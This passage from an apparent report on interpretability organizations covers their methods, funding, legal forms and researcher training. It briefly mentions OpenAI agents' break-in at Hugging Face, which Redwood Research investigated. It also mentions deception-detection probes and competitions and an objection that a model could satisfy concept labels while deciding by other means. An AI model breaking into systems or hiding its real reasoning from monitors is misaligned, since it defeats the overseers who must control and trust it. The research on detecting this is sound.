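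A flexible enough method might find a complicated shape in almost any data, so the team repeated the regression after randomly reassigning the beliefs to different texts. The fractal collapsed to a point at the centre. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during the model's training.

In another experiment, they used a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's activations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For the distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token. No single layer held the full pattern, and the researchers saw it clearly only when they combined the activations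 from all layers.

As with probes, this shows that the activations contain the beliefs, but not how the network computes or uses them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the computation. A transformer can't follow the update rule above directly, because the rule handles one token at a time and a transformer processes a whole passage in parallel. The researchers examined the activations after the attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, and after the next layer, which turns the intermediate pattern into the final one. In its list of publications, Simplex summarizes the result as Bayesian updating within the limits of the network's architecture.

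The theory makes unusually precise predictions, but researchers can test them strictly only when they have designed the hidden process that generates the data. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English text, or even how many there are. Simplex would have to find useful approximations of those states before its theory could explain a commercial chatbot's internal representations.

Simplex has kept to this programme. Astera describes the group as its largest effort to understand intelligence scientifically, and the founders of Resolution said in 2026 that Simplex was scaling up.

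### Leap Laboratories: from models to scientific data

Leap Laboratories, also called Leap Labs, grew out of Jessica Rumbelow's work in 2019, when she was building AI systems for pathology and wondered what they had learned from their data. According to Leap Labs, the systems had sometimes learned things that Rumbelow didn't know. She later helped discover glitch tokens, strings of text that make language models behave strangely, and the attention this work received helped her raise money for a company. She founded it in London in 2023 with Jugal Patel, who had a background in finance and operations.

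Leap's first funding was charitable. The grant page *Jessica Rumbelow* describes a plan to automate interpretability for many kinds of model and to sustain long-term research with commercial income. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $230,000 for research on model-agnostic interpretability (*Leap Labs Interpretability Research*). Leap also looked for investors, and the venture capital firm Speedinvest now lists Leap among its companies.

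In its launch announcement, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine". A user would supply a model and preferably some of its training data, and the engine would return a readable explanation of what the model had learned. This was more ambitious than an SAE, which someone has to train separately for each model. Leap Labs also wanted its methods to give the same answer regardless of the random numbers they started with, and to assume as little as possible about the design of future models.

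Leap later repurposed the engine from debugging models to helping scientists, who may care about a model only as a way to find patterns in data. For example, if a network accurately predicts which crops will survive a drought, it must have learned some relationship between the plants' traits and their survival. Explaining the network would give the scientist a hypothesis to test, which could be more valuable than the predictions.

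Leap's paper *The Discovery Engine* describes a system that automatically trains deep learning models on a scientific dataset, then uses interpretability to identify complex relationships in the data. The paper reports that the system is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needs only hundreds of samples, where deep learning might otherwise need hundreds of thousands. Small sample requirements matter in fields such as crop science, where one sample can take a whole growing season. Goodfire has a similar aim but mostly studies large models that other organizations have trained.

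Speed and small samples also make false discoveries more likely. If a program tests 1,000 chance patterns at the common 5% significance threshold, it will report about 50 as significant. A pattern found in a few hundred samples therefore needs testing on new data, and even if it holds up, it may not be causal. Leap's early demand for reproducible methods helps catch false discoveries, because a relationship that disappears when someone retrains the model is unlikely to be real.

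Leap chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. According to a company profile from The AI Conference, crop science could give Leap a way into the drug industry, which is harder to enter, because agricultural data resemble pharmaceutical data and large companies such as Bayer work in both fields. In materials science, Leap planned to start with energy.

The change also suited what Leap's founder wanted from AI. Leap Labs' *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls faster scientific discovery AI's real promise and expresses hope for much better medicine and longer lives. The original grant application put more emphasis on safety, presenting transparent models as a way to make AI safer and more accountable. Interpretability remained Leap's main technique, but a biologist trying to improve crops doesn't need it to explain a frontier model.

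### Guide Labs: building models with concepts inside

Guide Labs, unlike most of the field, holds that developers should design models to be understandable from the start. Its co-founder and chief executive, the machine learning researcher Julius Adebayo, proposed this in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). He argues that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible explanations but no reliable way to control the models.

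Guide Labs went through the startup programme Y Combinator and then raised a $9.3 million seed round. It announced that Initialized Capital had led the round and that Y Combinator had also invested. Its first intended customers included organizations in medicine, lending and drug discovery, where, according to Y Combinator's *Guide Labs*, experts need to know why a model gave an answer.

FAR.AI had tried something similar in 2023 with codebook features, which replace a network's activations with learned codes. Guide Labs went further and trained a large language model with recognizable concepts built in. Near the end of the network, the model has to express its activations as concept strengths, which it uses to calculate scores for possible next words.

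A simplified example shows what this makes possible. Suppose the model is writing a contract, with the law concept at strength 5 and the French concept at strength 2. Each unit of law adds 0.6 to the score of the word "hereby", and each unit of French subtracts 0.5. The score is

5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.

The user can see exactly how much each concept contributed. Setting "law" to zero would lower the score to −1, and the model would probably choose a different word. Because the concepts are part of the model, the explanation matches what the last step computes. With an ordinary model, a researcher would first have to train an SAE, which reproduces the activations only approximately.

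In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs suggests that developers could turn down a harmful concept directly instead of using thousands of safety training examples.

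Steerling also suggests that interpretable models don't have to be much less capable. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reported that its performance was within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models also differ in their design and choice of data. To isolate it, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the concepts and one without.

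A second report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), provides broader evidence. The company trained both standard models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models, which start with masked or noisy text and gradually fill it in. The largest used about a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. Guide Labs found that both capability and interpretability improved with scale. If this continues, developers of larger models wouldn't have to choose between the two.

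A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes the more basic objection that the model might learn to activate the right labels while making its real decisions in some other way. Its author understood the model to be a diffusion model with an SAE before the final step, trained so that the SAE's features match labelled concepts. This resembles training a model against a probe, which the author calls "The Most Forbidden Technique".

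The design partly addresses this objection, since the model computes its words from the concepts, and changing a concept's strength changes the words. But a concept may carry information that its label doesn't describe. For example, small variations in the strength of "law" could encode something unrelated to law. The earlier layers, which set each concept's strength, are also much like those of an ordinary network. A user can see that the law concept led to "hereby", but still has to investigate the rest of the model to learn why that concept was active.

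Adebayo is more confident, saying in an interview reported by Dataconomy that the basic science was done and that training interpretable models had become an engineering problem. The company now wants to match frontier models that have far more parameters. Its $9.3 million in seed money would hardly cover training on that scale, so it will need much more capital or a larger developer willing to adopt its design.

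### What small groups could do, and why some wanted to grow

Neuronpedia could bring together data from competing companies. Any frontier lab had the engineers to build such a site, but little reason to maintain its rivals' data for years. Lin's small team had no models of its own to promote, and could host both SAEs and research that criticized them.

Timaeus and Simplex could spend years on theories that might never be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team would struggle to justify two years of work on the geometry of error landscapes under its pragmatic rules. Guide Labs took a different risk by changing the design of the model. A frontier lab is less likely to do this with its main product, because it would lose customers if the model were weaker.

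Three of the groups changed course. Neuronpedia gave up its game within about a year and became a research service. Leap moved from explaining AI models to explaining data, which was probably the largest change of the five. Timaeus's leaders kept their theory but made it part of a wider alignment programme. Simplex and Guide Labs have mostly pursued the ideas they started with.

The founders of Resolution think small groups can take such work only so far. They argue in their launch announcement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how companies build frontier AI. They say superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which would give separate groups that exchange ideas every six months few chances to build on one another's work. They want AI agents to do much of the research, which requires a lot of computing power, and they expect the labs to share their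 best models only with organizations that have strong security. A large organization can spread the cost of computing power and security over many projects.

They also think singular learning theory needs to be combined with other research, because it may show when to intervene in training to influence a model, but not how the model should behave. The researchers from the AI Security Institute bring methods for supervising models more capable than people, which could help fill that gap. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to give its divisions considerable freedom over research and hiring, because its founders want to keep the focus and independence of small teams.

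Timaeus began with $142,000. Its successor, Resolution, received $108 million from Coefficient Giving and will get another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power, according to its post *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to outside researchers and the shared infrastructure it depends on.

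## Grants, investment and legal form compared

Interpretability organizations get their money from donors, investors and customers. The table uses amounts that the organizations or their funders have published.

| Organization | Legal form | Main source of money | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | PBC | Investors | $207 million |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Grants | More than $30 million committed in 2025 alone |
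| Guide Labs | Company | Investors | $9.3 million |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations | $6.9 million up to the end of 2024 |
| Apollo Research | Project of a charity, then a PBC from 2026 | Grants and contracts, then also investors | About $3.7 million in two grants, plus an undisclosed investment |
| Timaeus | Project of a charity | Grants | About $1.7 million before it became part of Resolution |

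Apollo's two listed grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, total $3,714,180. Goodfire's three rounds raised about 56 times as much. At the $200,000 per person per year that Apollo budgeted in 2023, Apollo's grants would fund about 19 person-years of work and Goodfire's rounds would fund 1,035. Goodfire's money will fund fewer person-years than that, because working with trillion-parameter models costs much more than Apollo's early experiments did.

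FAR.AI's largest grant was $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy recommended it in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Goodfire's Series B would provide $50 million a year if spent over the same period.

These figures don't show how much each organization spends on interpretability. FAR.AI's grant also pays for a governance team, internships and fellowships. When Open Philanthropy made its second grant to Apollo, it listed the areas of work as interpretability, evaluations and governance. Goodfire spends part of its money on building and selling products. FAR.AI also passes on some of its income as grants. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records $12 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2024 for FAR.AI to distribute for technical AI safety research.

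### What the law requires of a PBC

Delaware, where most US startups with outside investors incorporate, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter, but doesn't set how much weight each gets. If a customer wanted to train a model against Goodfire's best deception detector, for example, Goodfire's directors would have to consider the sale, the danger to the public and the company's stated purpose, and could probably defend either accepting or refusing.

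Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce this duty. At Goodfire's February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion, 2% was worth about $25 million. If the company's shares traded on a national stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million would be enough. The public benefit doesn't give directors a duty to outsiders, so a safety group or a member of the public can't sue them under this rule.

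A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about the results and an assessment of them. The company can keep the report private unless its charter or bylaws require publication, and it doesn't need an outside body to certify its progress.

Shareholders with enough shares to sue would still find it hard to win. On 29 July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC raised capital from two existing investors, one of which had two representatives on the board. The investors received debt that they could convert into shares, which would increase their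 stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of independent directors that had negotiated the deal, mainly because they believed it hadn't properly checked whether better terms were available.

Directors selling control of an ordinary Delaware company have to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that a PBC's directors can't make this their only aim, because they have to balance it against the other two interests. It dismissed the claims under a provision that protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Simmerman and fellow lawyers concluded in their analysis that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility.

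This flexibility could help a board protect the company's mission. If Goodfire is a Delaware company and had decided to sell, its directors could have accepted a lower offer from a buyer that promised to keep serving all AI developers. But they could also have chosen OpenAI and argued that its resources would make interpretability more useful. Goodfire didn't need PBC status to turn OpenAI down, since an ordinary board can also refuse to sell.

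The case also shows that investors can gain control of a PBC when it runs short of money. The Delaware subchapter does not require a special vote to give up PBC status, so shareholders can do this under the ordinary rules for changing a company's charter. A founder who wants stronger protection has to write it into the company's own rules.

### Apollo's conversion

Apollo tried to do this when it became a PBC. It announced the change on 20 January 2026, but had publicly raised the possibility when it launched in 2023, and says it was open about this with the foundations that funded it. Before the change, it was a project of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities.

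Apollo Research gave three main reasons for preferring a company to a nonprofit. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety research and tools were far behind what the most capable AI systems required, and that a company could expand faster. Finally, it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

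The venture capital firm 50Y led a seed round to pay for Apollo's products. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to raise, but published neither the amount nor a valuation. Juniper also took part in Goodfire's Series B. Macroscopic both invests and gives grants for AI safety, so the same funder can support either kind of organization.

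The new company needed the rights to methods and software that Apollo had developed as a nonprofit. Donors had funded charitable work, and the same leaders would now run a business that used the results, so if the company had paid too little, its shareholders would have gained at the charity's expense. A merger can also raise legal problems. Delaware, for instance, doesn't allow a nonprofit corporation without shares to merge with a PBC. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. It has not published the price or a list of what it bought, so outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair or whether the sale included any of the interpretability team's work.

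Apollo had not yet decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but promised to spend its remaining funds on the same mission. The examples it gave were building up the field of evaluations, studying the science of scheming, and working on governance to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Interpretability was not among them, although earlier grants had paid for it.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats, which it calls mission seats, for directors who are independent of both Apollo and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts about advanced AI. The mission seats are the third and sixth on the board, which had three seats when Apollo made the announcement.

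If each director has one equal vote, the other directors can outvote the one mission director by two to one now, and would be able to outvote two mission directors by four to two on a board of six. Mission directors can still slow a decision, demand information or resign in protest. Apollo has not said whether they can veto anything, such as a sale of the company, or who can remove them. It said it was still working on other safeguards.

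Apollo also put product development in a separate arm from research, and donors will still fund part of its research and governance work. In May 2026, it reported that it had opened a San Francisco office with three people and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year.

### Payment from AI developers

Nonprofits can also sell services, as FAR.AI does. Its policy, published in *We are committed to transparency*, is to charge for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that charitable money doesn't subsidize them. It may offer discounts or free help to governments, standards bodies and other nonprofits.

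FAR.AI takes no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers or charitable bodies acting for them. If its only other income were the $9.56 million a year from its largest grant, developers could pay it up to $1.06 million. Each additional dollar from a developer would require nine from other sources, so the cap makes FAR.AI less dependent on developers but more dependent on donors. A nonprofit with this rule also couldn't build a large business from work for frontier labs, which Apollo wants to do.

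FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has refused contracts that would restrict this right. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a security flaw, but won't do so to protect a company from its competitors. The public may still learn little about some of this work, because FAR.AI signs nondisclosure agreements, often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models, and may give the client ownership of what it produces. But it won't sign anything that stops it from commenting freely on models that are already public.

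Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve proper payment. It says it generally asks for a fair market price and wants evaluation to develop into an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organization can't work on its evaluation.

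Apollo's published rules don't limit how much of its revenue can come from the companies it tests. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. An auditor may lose a client by being too strict or lose its reputation by being too lenient. The risk to reputation restrains evaluators only if outsiders can discover their mistakes, which is difficult when the evidence is inside an unreleased model.

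Transluce makes the opposite case, that donations let it build its tools openly and put the public interest ahead of its commercial interests when the two conflict. They also help it hire senior people and take on projects that might not produce results for years. One example of its public-interest work is the AI Evaluator Forum, which it set up to agree on common rules for outside evaluators. The forum's first standard sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence. Every careful evaluator would benefit from such a standard, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

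### Arguments for and against investment

Goodfire's case shows that investors can provide much more money than grantmakers, and quickly, since the company raised its three rounds within about 18 months. Startups can also offer staff shares, which helps with pay, a problem for Apollo as a nonprofit. But Transluce, also a nonprofit, says it regularly competes with top AI labs for staff and wins.

A company that sells tools may also get to study models and data that its customers would not show to other outsiders, but this advantage is limited because some nonprofits get inside access too. OpenAI's embedded assessments involve two PBCs and two nonprofits under the same protocols, which include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. OpenAI also brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

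Secrecy is a greater concern when an organization sells its methods. Competitors can copy any method Goodfire publishes in full, and its customers may not want anyone to know what it found in their models. Goodfire has still published a lot of research. Nonprofits can be secretive too, as Apollo's interpretability team was for six months. Legal form seems to affect secrecy less than the terms of each contract do.

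Investors can pressure a company even if they agree with its mission, since venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own backers. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire at the price The Information reported, the shares investors bought for $150 million in February would have been worth about $600 million, assuming all shares were treated equally. Goodfire turned the sale down, which suggests that its leaders and investors either cared about its independence or expected it to be worth even more later. The second reason would become much weaker if Goodfire ran short of money.

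Investment can also tie an organization to the companies it examines. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, and Apollo's published rules would not allow such an arrangement with a company it evaluates. This is a smaller problem for a tool that customers can test themselves. Rakuten, for example, can check whether Goodfire's probes find the personal information in its messages. But the public can't repeat a safety assessment of an unreleased model and has to trust the assessor. For such assessments, a limit like FAR.AI's, or Transluce's practice of taking no payment for evaluations, offers better protection than PBC status.

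### Dependence on a few donors

Grants have a similar problem because a few funders provide most of the money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough estimates of what each funder spends on AI safety, including much work unrelated to interpretability. The table gives the figures for six funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 (millions) | Expected in 2026 (millions) |
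|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 | $1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | $30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 | $100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 | $20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 75% of the six funders' total in 2025 and 57% of the total expected in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so a new group's funding may depend heavily on whether Coefficient's staff have noticed it.

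Coefficient Giving, under its former name, gave FAR.AI a $28.7 million grant. That was about 95% of FAR.AI's funding for the year, if FAR.AI counted the whole grant and its total was close to $30 million. Yet in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the organization said that diverse funding helps it stay independent and withstand changes in donors' priorities.

Some of the people who influence smaller grants also appear more than once. Evan Hubinger helped fund both Apollo and Timaeus, and Neel Nanda backed Neuronpedia's grant application and publicly encouraged donations to Transluce. People who know the field well can judge a proposal quickly, but they may share blind spots.

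More donors may soon appear, but many will owe their wealth to AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, the Associated Press reported.

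Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI will then depend on how highly investors value the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so it didn't need OpenAI's money when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A similar group would be in a weaker position if its main donors held a fortune in OpenAI shares, because a damaging report could make those donors poorer. The OpenAI Foundation already owns a large stake in OpenAI and expects to become one of the biggest funders of AI safety. FAR.AI's cap may cover money from such a foundation, depending on whether FAR.AI considers the foundation to be acting for the company.

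### What funders asked of interpretability researchers

Funders also influence which research gets done. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas, seven of them under model transparency. Applications closed on 15 April. That month, Goodfire raised $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas.

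Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics, including only one of the seven on transparency. That topic was using white-box techniques for realistic tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy said there had been few cases in which interpretability did better than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Its more detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), therefore required applicants to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives. For example, a project on steering should also try prompting the model or training it further. In one experiment cited in the guide, steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than a well-written prompt.

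Researchers who proposed to monitor models with probes had to meet a similar requirement. Those with many labelled examples also had to use them to train the model itself as a classifier, while those with few had to compare the probe with a prompted model. A probe that performed worse alone could still be worthwhile if it improved the results when combined with the other method. Apollo had made much the same comparison when it gave its deception transcripts to GPT-4o.

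Open Philanthropy also wanted the field to rely less on SAEs. It called them a significant breakthrough, but listed problems with their errors and with the assumption that all features are sparse. It preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing techniques over ones that slightly improved a standard score. For example, it suggested decomposing a model's weights directly, building on research that Apollo's team had just published. At least one major funder was therefore interested in this approach a few months before the work moved to Goodfire. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for grants to start new research organizations than for other grants.

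The foundation set a high bar for some topics, including the design of more transparent models, which was Guide Labs' approach. It advised applicants to choose something else if they could, though it would still consider a model that was less capable than mainstream ones if it was at least as good as Pythia. Guide Labs instead found investors. A nonprofit with an unfashionable idea may have few other places to apply, whereas a company has to convince only one group of investors that it can make money.

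The call was more open to the kind of theory that Timaeus studies. Outside the transparency group, Open Philanthropy asked for theoretical work on how a model's internal structure develops during training and why models behave well or badly in new situations. It warned that basic research often takes years to produce useful techniques, but thought there might still be enough time for it to matter.

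In 2026, Schmidt Sciences issued a narrower call for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer their reasoning to prevent it. Projects could receive a total of $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals*. Schmidt Sciences described this as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if it produced signs of meaningful progress.

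Schmidt Sciences also announced an interpretability competition for researchers at universities and nonprofits. Red teams will prepare tests of deception, and blue teams will have to find the deception without knowing in advance what to look for. This is a harder test than most published experiments on deception probes, in which the same researchers chose both the deceptive behaviour and the detection method.

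## How newcomers entered these organizations, and how careers changed

MATS, a mentoring programme that lasts about three months, is the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. Founders of several interpretability organizations took part in it, and some researchers at those organizations now mentor in it. Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs MATS, joined its pilot of about five participants in the winter of 2021–22. By January 2026, 446 people had taken part. Kidd described who gets in and what they do afterwards in an interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

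### Getting into MATS

MATS fellows received $4,800 a month in summer 2023. For summer 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, along with a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. It has since raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for the programme that starts in January 2027.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. MATS used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short and to help score the rest. For experimental research, the score was

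0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R stands for research skills, T for technical ability and S for soft skills. Half of T came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from maths. MATS also multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's research was directly relevant to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

A physicist who gets 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for soft skills, 6 for machine learning, 8 for software and 9 for maths would have a technical score (T) of 7.2. If the research is directly relevant, the total is 4 + 2.52 + 1.05 = 7.57. If MATS considers it distant, the total falls to 5.97, and even a perfect technical score would raise it only to 6.95. A scientist from another field would therefore gain a lot by completing a small interpretability project before applying.

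The 600 or so applicants with the highest scores could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. Before 2026, mentors had run most of the selection themselves, and some set demanding tests. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a notice from 2025, describes one of the hardest. Applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their own and wrote up the results. Nanda's ideal application taught him something new. He chose about 32 applicants for five weeks of paid online training, then took about eight of them to Berkeley for the 12-week programme. He chose those eight largely on the basis of a two-week research sprint in pairs, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*.

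These tests favour people who can already do some research, but they don't require a degree. Kidd said about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree and about 15% had a doctorate. The median age was 27.

### Working with a mentor

Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, who moved from Apollo to Goodfire, mentor MATS fellows together. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, they offer one to two hours of individual meetings a week and expect fellows to work for days at a time without supervision. Applicants normally need earlier interpretability work, such as a small project with public results, but the mentors may make exceptions for outstanding candidates. Projects should draw on parameter decomposition or related ideas, but Sharkey doesn't assign topics because he thinks people do better research on questions they chose themselves.

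Other mentors have come from Apollo, including its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and Transluce has also offered projects. A mentor can watch someone work for months before deciding whether to recommend them for a job. About three quarters of MATS fellows stay for an extension of six to twelve months. MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows in one cohort did so.

MATS reported that 87 people applied to mentor in its winter 2025 programme and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the previous summer's programme had room for only about 90 fellows. That winter, MATS gave a smaller share of places to interpretability and a larger share to evaluations and methods for supervising AI. The programme has grown since then, but the number of newcomers to interpretability may not have grown as fast.

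### Fellowships at Goodfire, FAR.AI and Anthropic

In autumn 2025, Goodfire advertised a three-month fellowship at its San Francisco office. Each fellow would work full time with a senior researcher and finish with a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. The subjects included discoveries from scientific models and ways to tell whether a language model has memorized its training data. Unlike Sharkey and Bushnaq's MATS stream, the fellowship was open to people with no background in interpretability, and Goodfire especially wanted good engineers.

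Goodfire said exceptional fellows could move into permanent research jobs. It promised "several" places and "competitive" pay without giving figures. A Goodfire job advertisement described the engineering fellowship as a small cohort. Goodfire has also offered a shorter fellowship of one to two months that could also lead to a job (*Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*).

FAR.AI planned to support at least 20 fellows a year, but the frontier labs train more people. Anthropic's programme, which began in early 2025, has had more than 200 fellows go through it, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Mechanistic interpretability is one of several subjects they can choose. Kidd thought the programme accepted about 2% of applicants, an even smaller share than MATS did.

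### What MATS alumni did next

MATS has published several sets of figures on its alumni, and they differ in whom they cover.

| Group | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 72 (46% response rate) | 78% worked on AI alignment or control |
| Extension after the winter 2023–24 programme | Not stated, from a cohort of 36 | 61% worked full time on AI safety within five months |
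| Alumni who finished before 2025 | Not stated | 80% worked on AI safety or security |

The best-documented survey covers the first four MATS programmes. According to MATS, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% is not an employment rate, because an independent researcher may have a secure grant or be looking for work. 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

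MATS surveyed about 157 alumni. 46% replied, and 56 reported working in the field. Alumni with good news may have been more likely to reply. The true share would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents worked in the field and 90% if all of them did, and it is probably somewhere in between.

Some MATS extension fellows were slow to find jobs, even after completing the main programme and several more months of research. MATS reported that by December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had found no employment. Only 6% worked at technical safety organizations, which is about two people if the whole cohort replied.

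Kidd applied the 80% figure to all 446 fellows and spoke of permanent jobs, but then said that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants. In its written announcements, MATS has usually limited the figure to people who finished before 2025, who have had more time to find work than recent fellows.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the survey's table and written summary are inconsistent about where respondents work. The answers about how the programme helped are more useful. Thirty-two respondents credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. These answers suggest that new researchers need people who will vouch for them as well as training.

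MATS also says that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety or security startups. Its examples include Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Laboratories. Hobbhahn says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Joseph Bloom, another alumnus, co-founded Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. MATS therefore helped train founders of a large share of the new interpretability organizations.

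### Eight researchers who moved

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 survey of the field, has six authors from Apollo, as well as Adrià Garriga-Alonso from FAR.AI and Bloom from Decode. Several of the paper's contributors moved soon afterwards, and the table shows what happened to these eight.

| Researcher | January 2025 | Latest known position |
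|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo | Principal investigator at Goodfire |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | Research scientist at Goodfire |
| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo | Google DeepMind |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Apollo | Google DeepMind, after FAR.AI |
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Apollo | Apollo's evaluations team, no longer listed by January 2026 |
| Alejandro Ortega | Apollo | AI policy researcher at Apollo |
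| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | FAR.AI | Independent researcher |
| Joseph Bloom | Decode Research | Head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |

Sharkey was a research engineer at Conjecture before he joined Apollo, so Goodfire was his third employer in the field. Bushnaq has a doctorate in physics and works on the theory behind interpretability. FAR.AI's page on Bilal Chughtai lists him at Google DeepMind.

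Heimersheim took a less direct route, working for two nonprofits and a frontier lab in little more than a year. He has a doctorate in astronomy and worked on parameter decomposition and deception detection at Apollo. He then joined FAR.AI, where he contributed to *Concept Influence*, which traced unwanted behaviour to training data. He left in February 2026 and now works at Google DeepMind, according to *Stefan Heimersheim*.

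Goldowsky-Dill stayed at Apollo for a while. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advertisement still online in October 2025, lists Goldowsky-Dill as a member of the evaluations team, but Apollo Research's *Team* no longer did by January 2026. Ortega was still on the staff list in Apollo Research's *About* in July 2026, but had been hired to work on governance, according to SCAI's *Alejandro Ortega* (2025). None of the five technical authors was on that list, which fits Apollo's move away from interpretability.

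Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability at Redwood Research before joining FAR.AI, where he helped reverse-engineer the Sokoban network. He is now an independent researcher interested in open-source methods that might let models align themselves, according to MATS's page *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, did independent interpretability research and was a MATS fellow under Nanda in the winter of 2023–24. He now leads a government team that studies interpretability and whether people can monitor AI systems, according to MATS's page *Joseph Bloom*.

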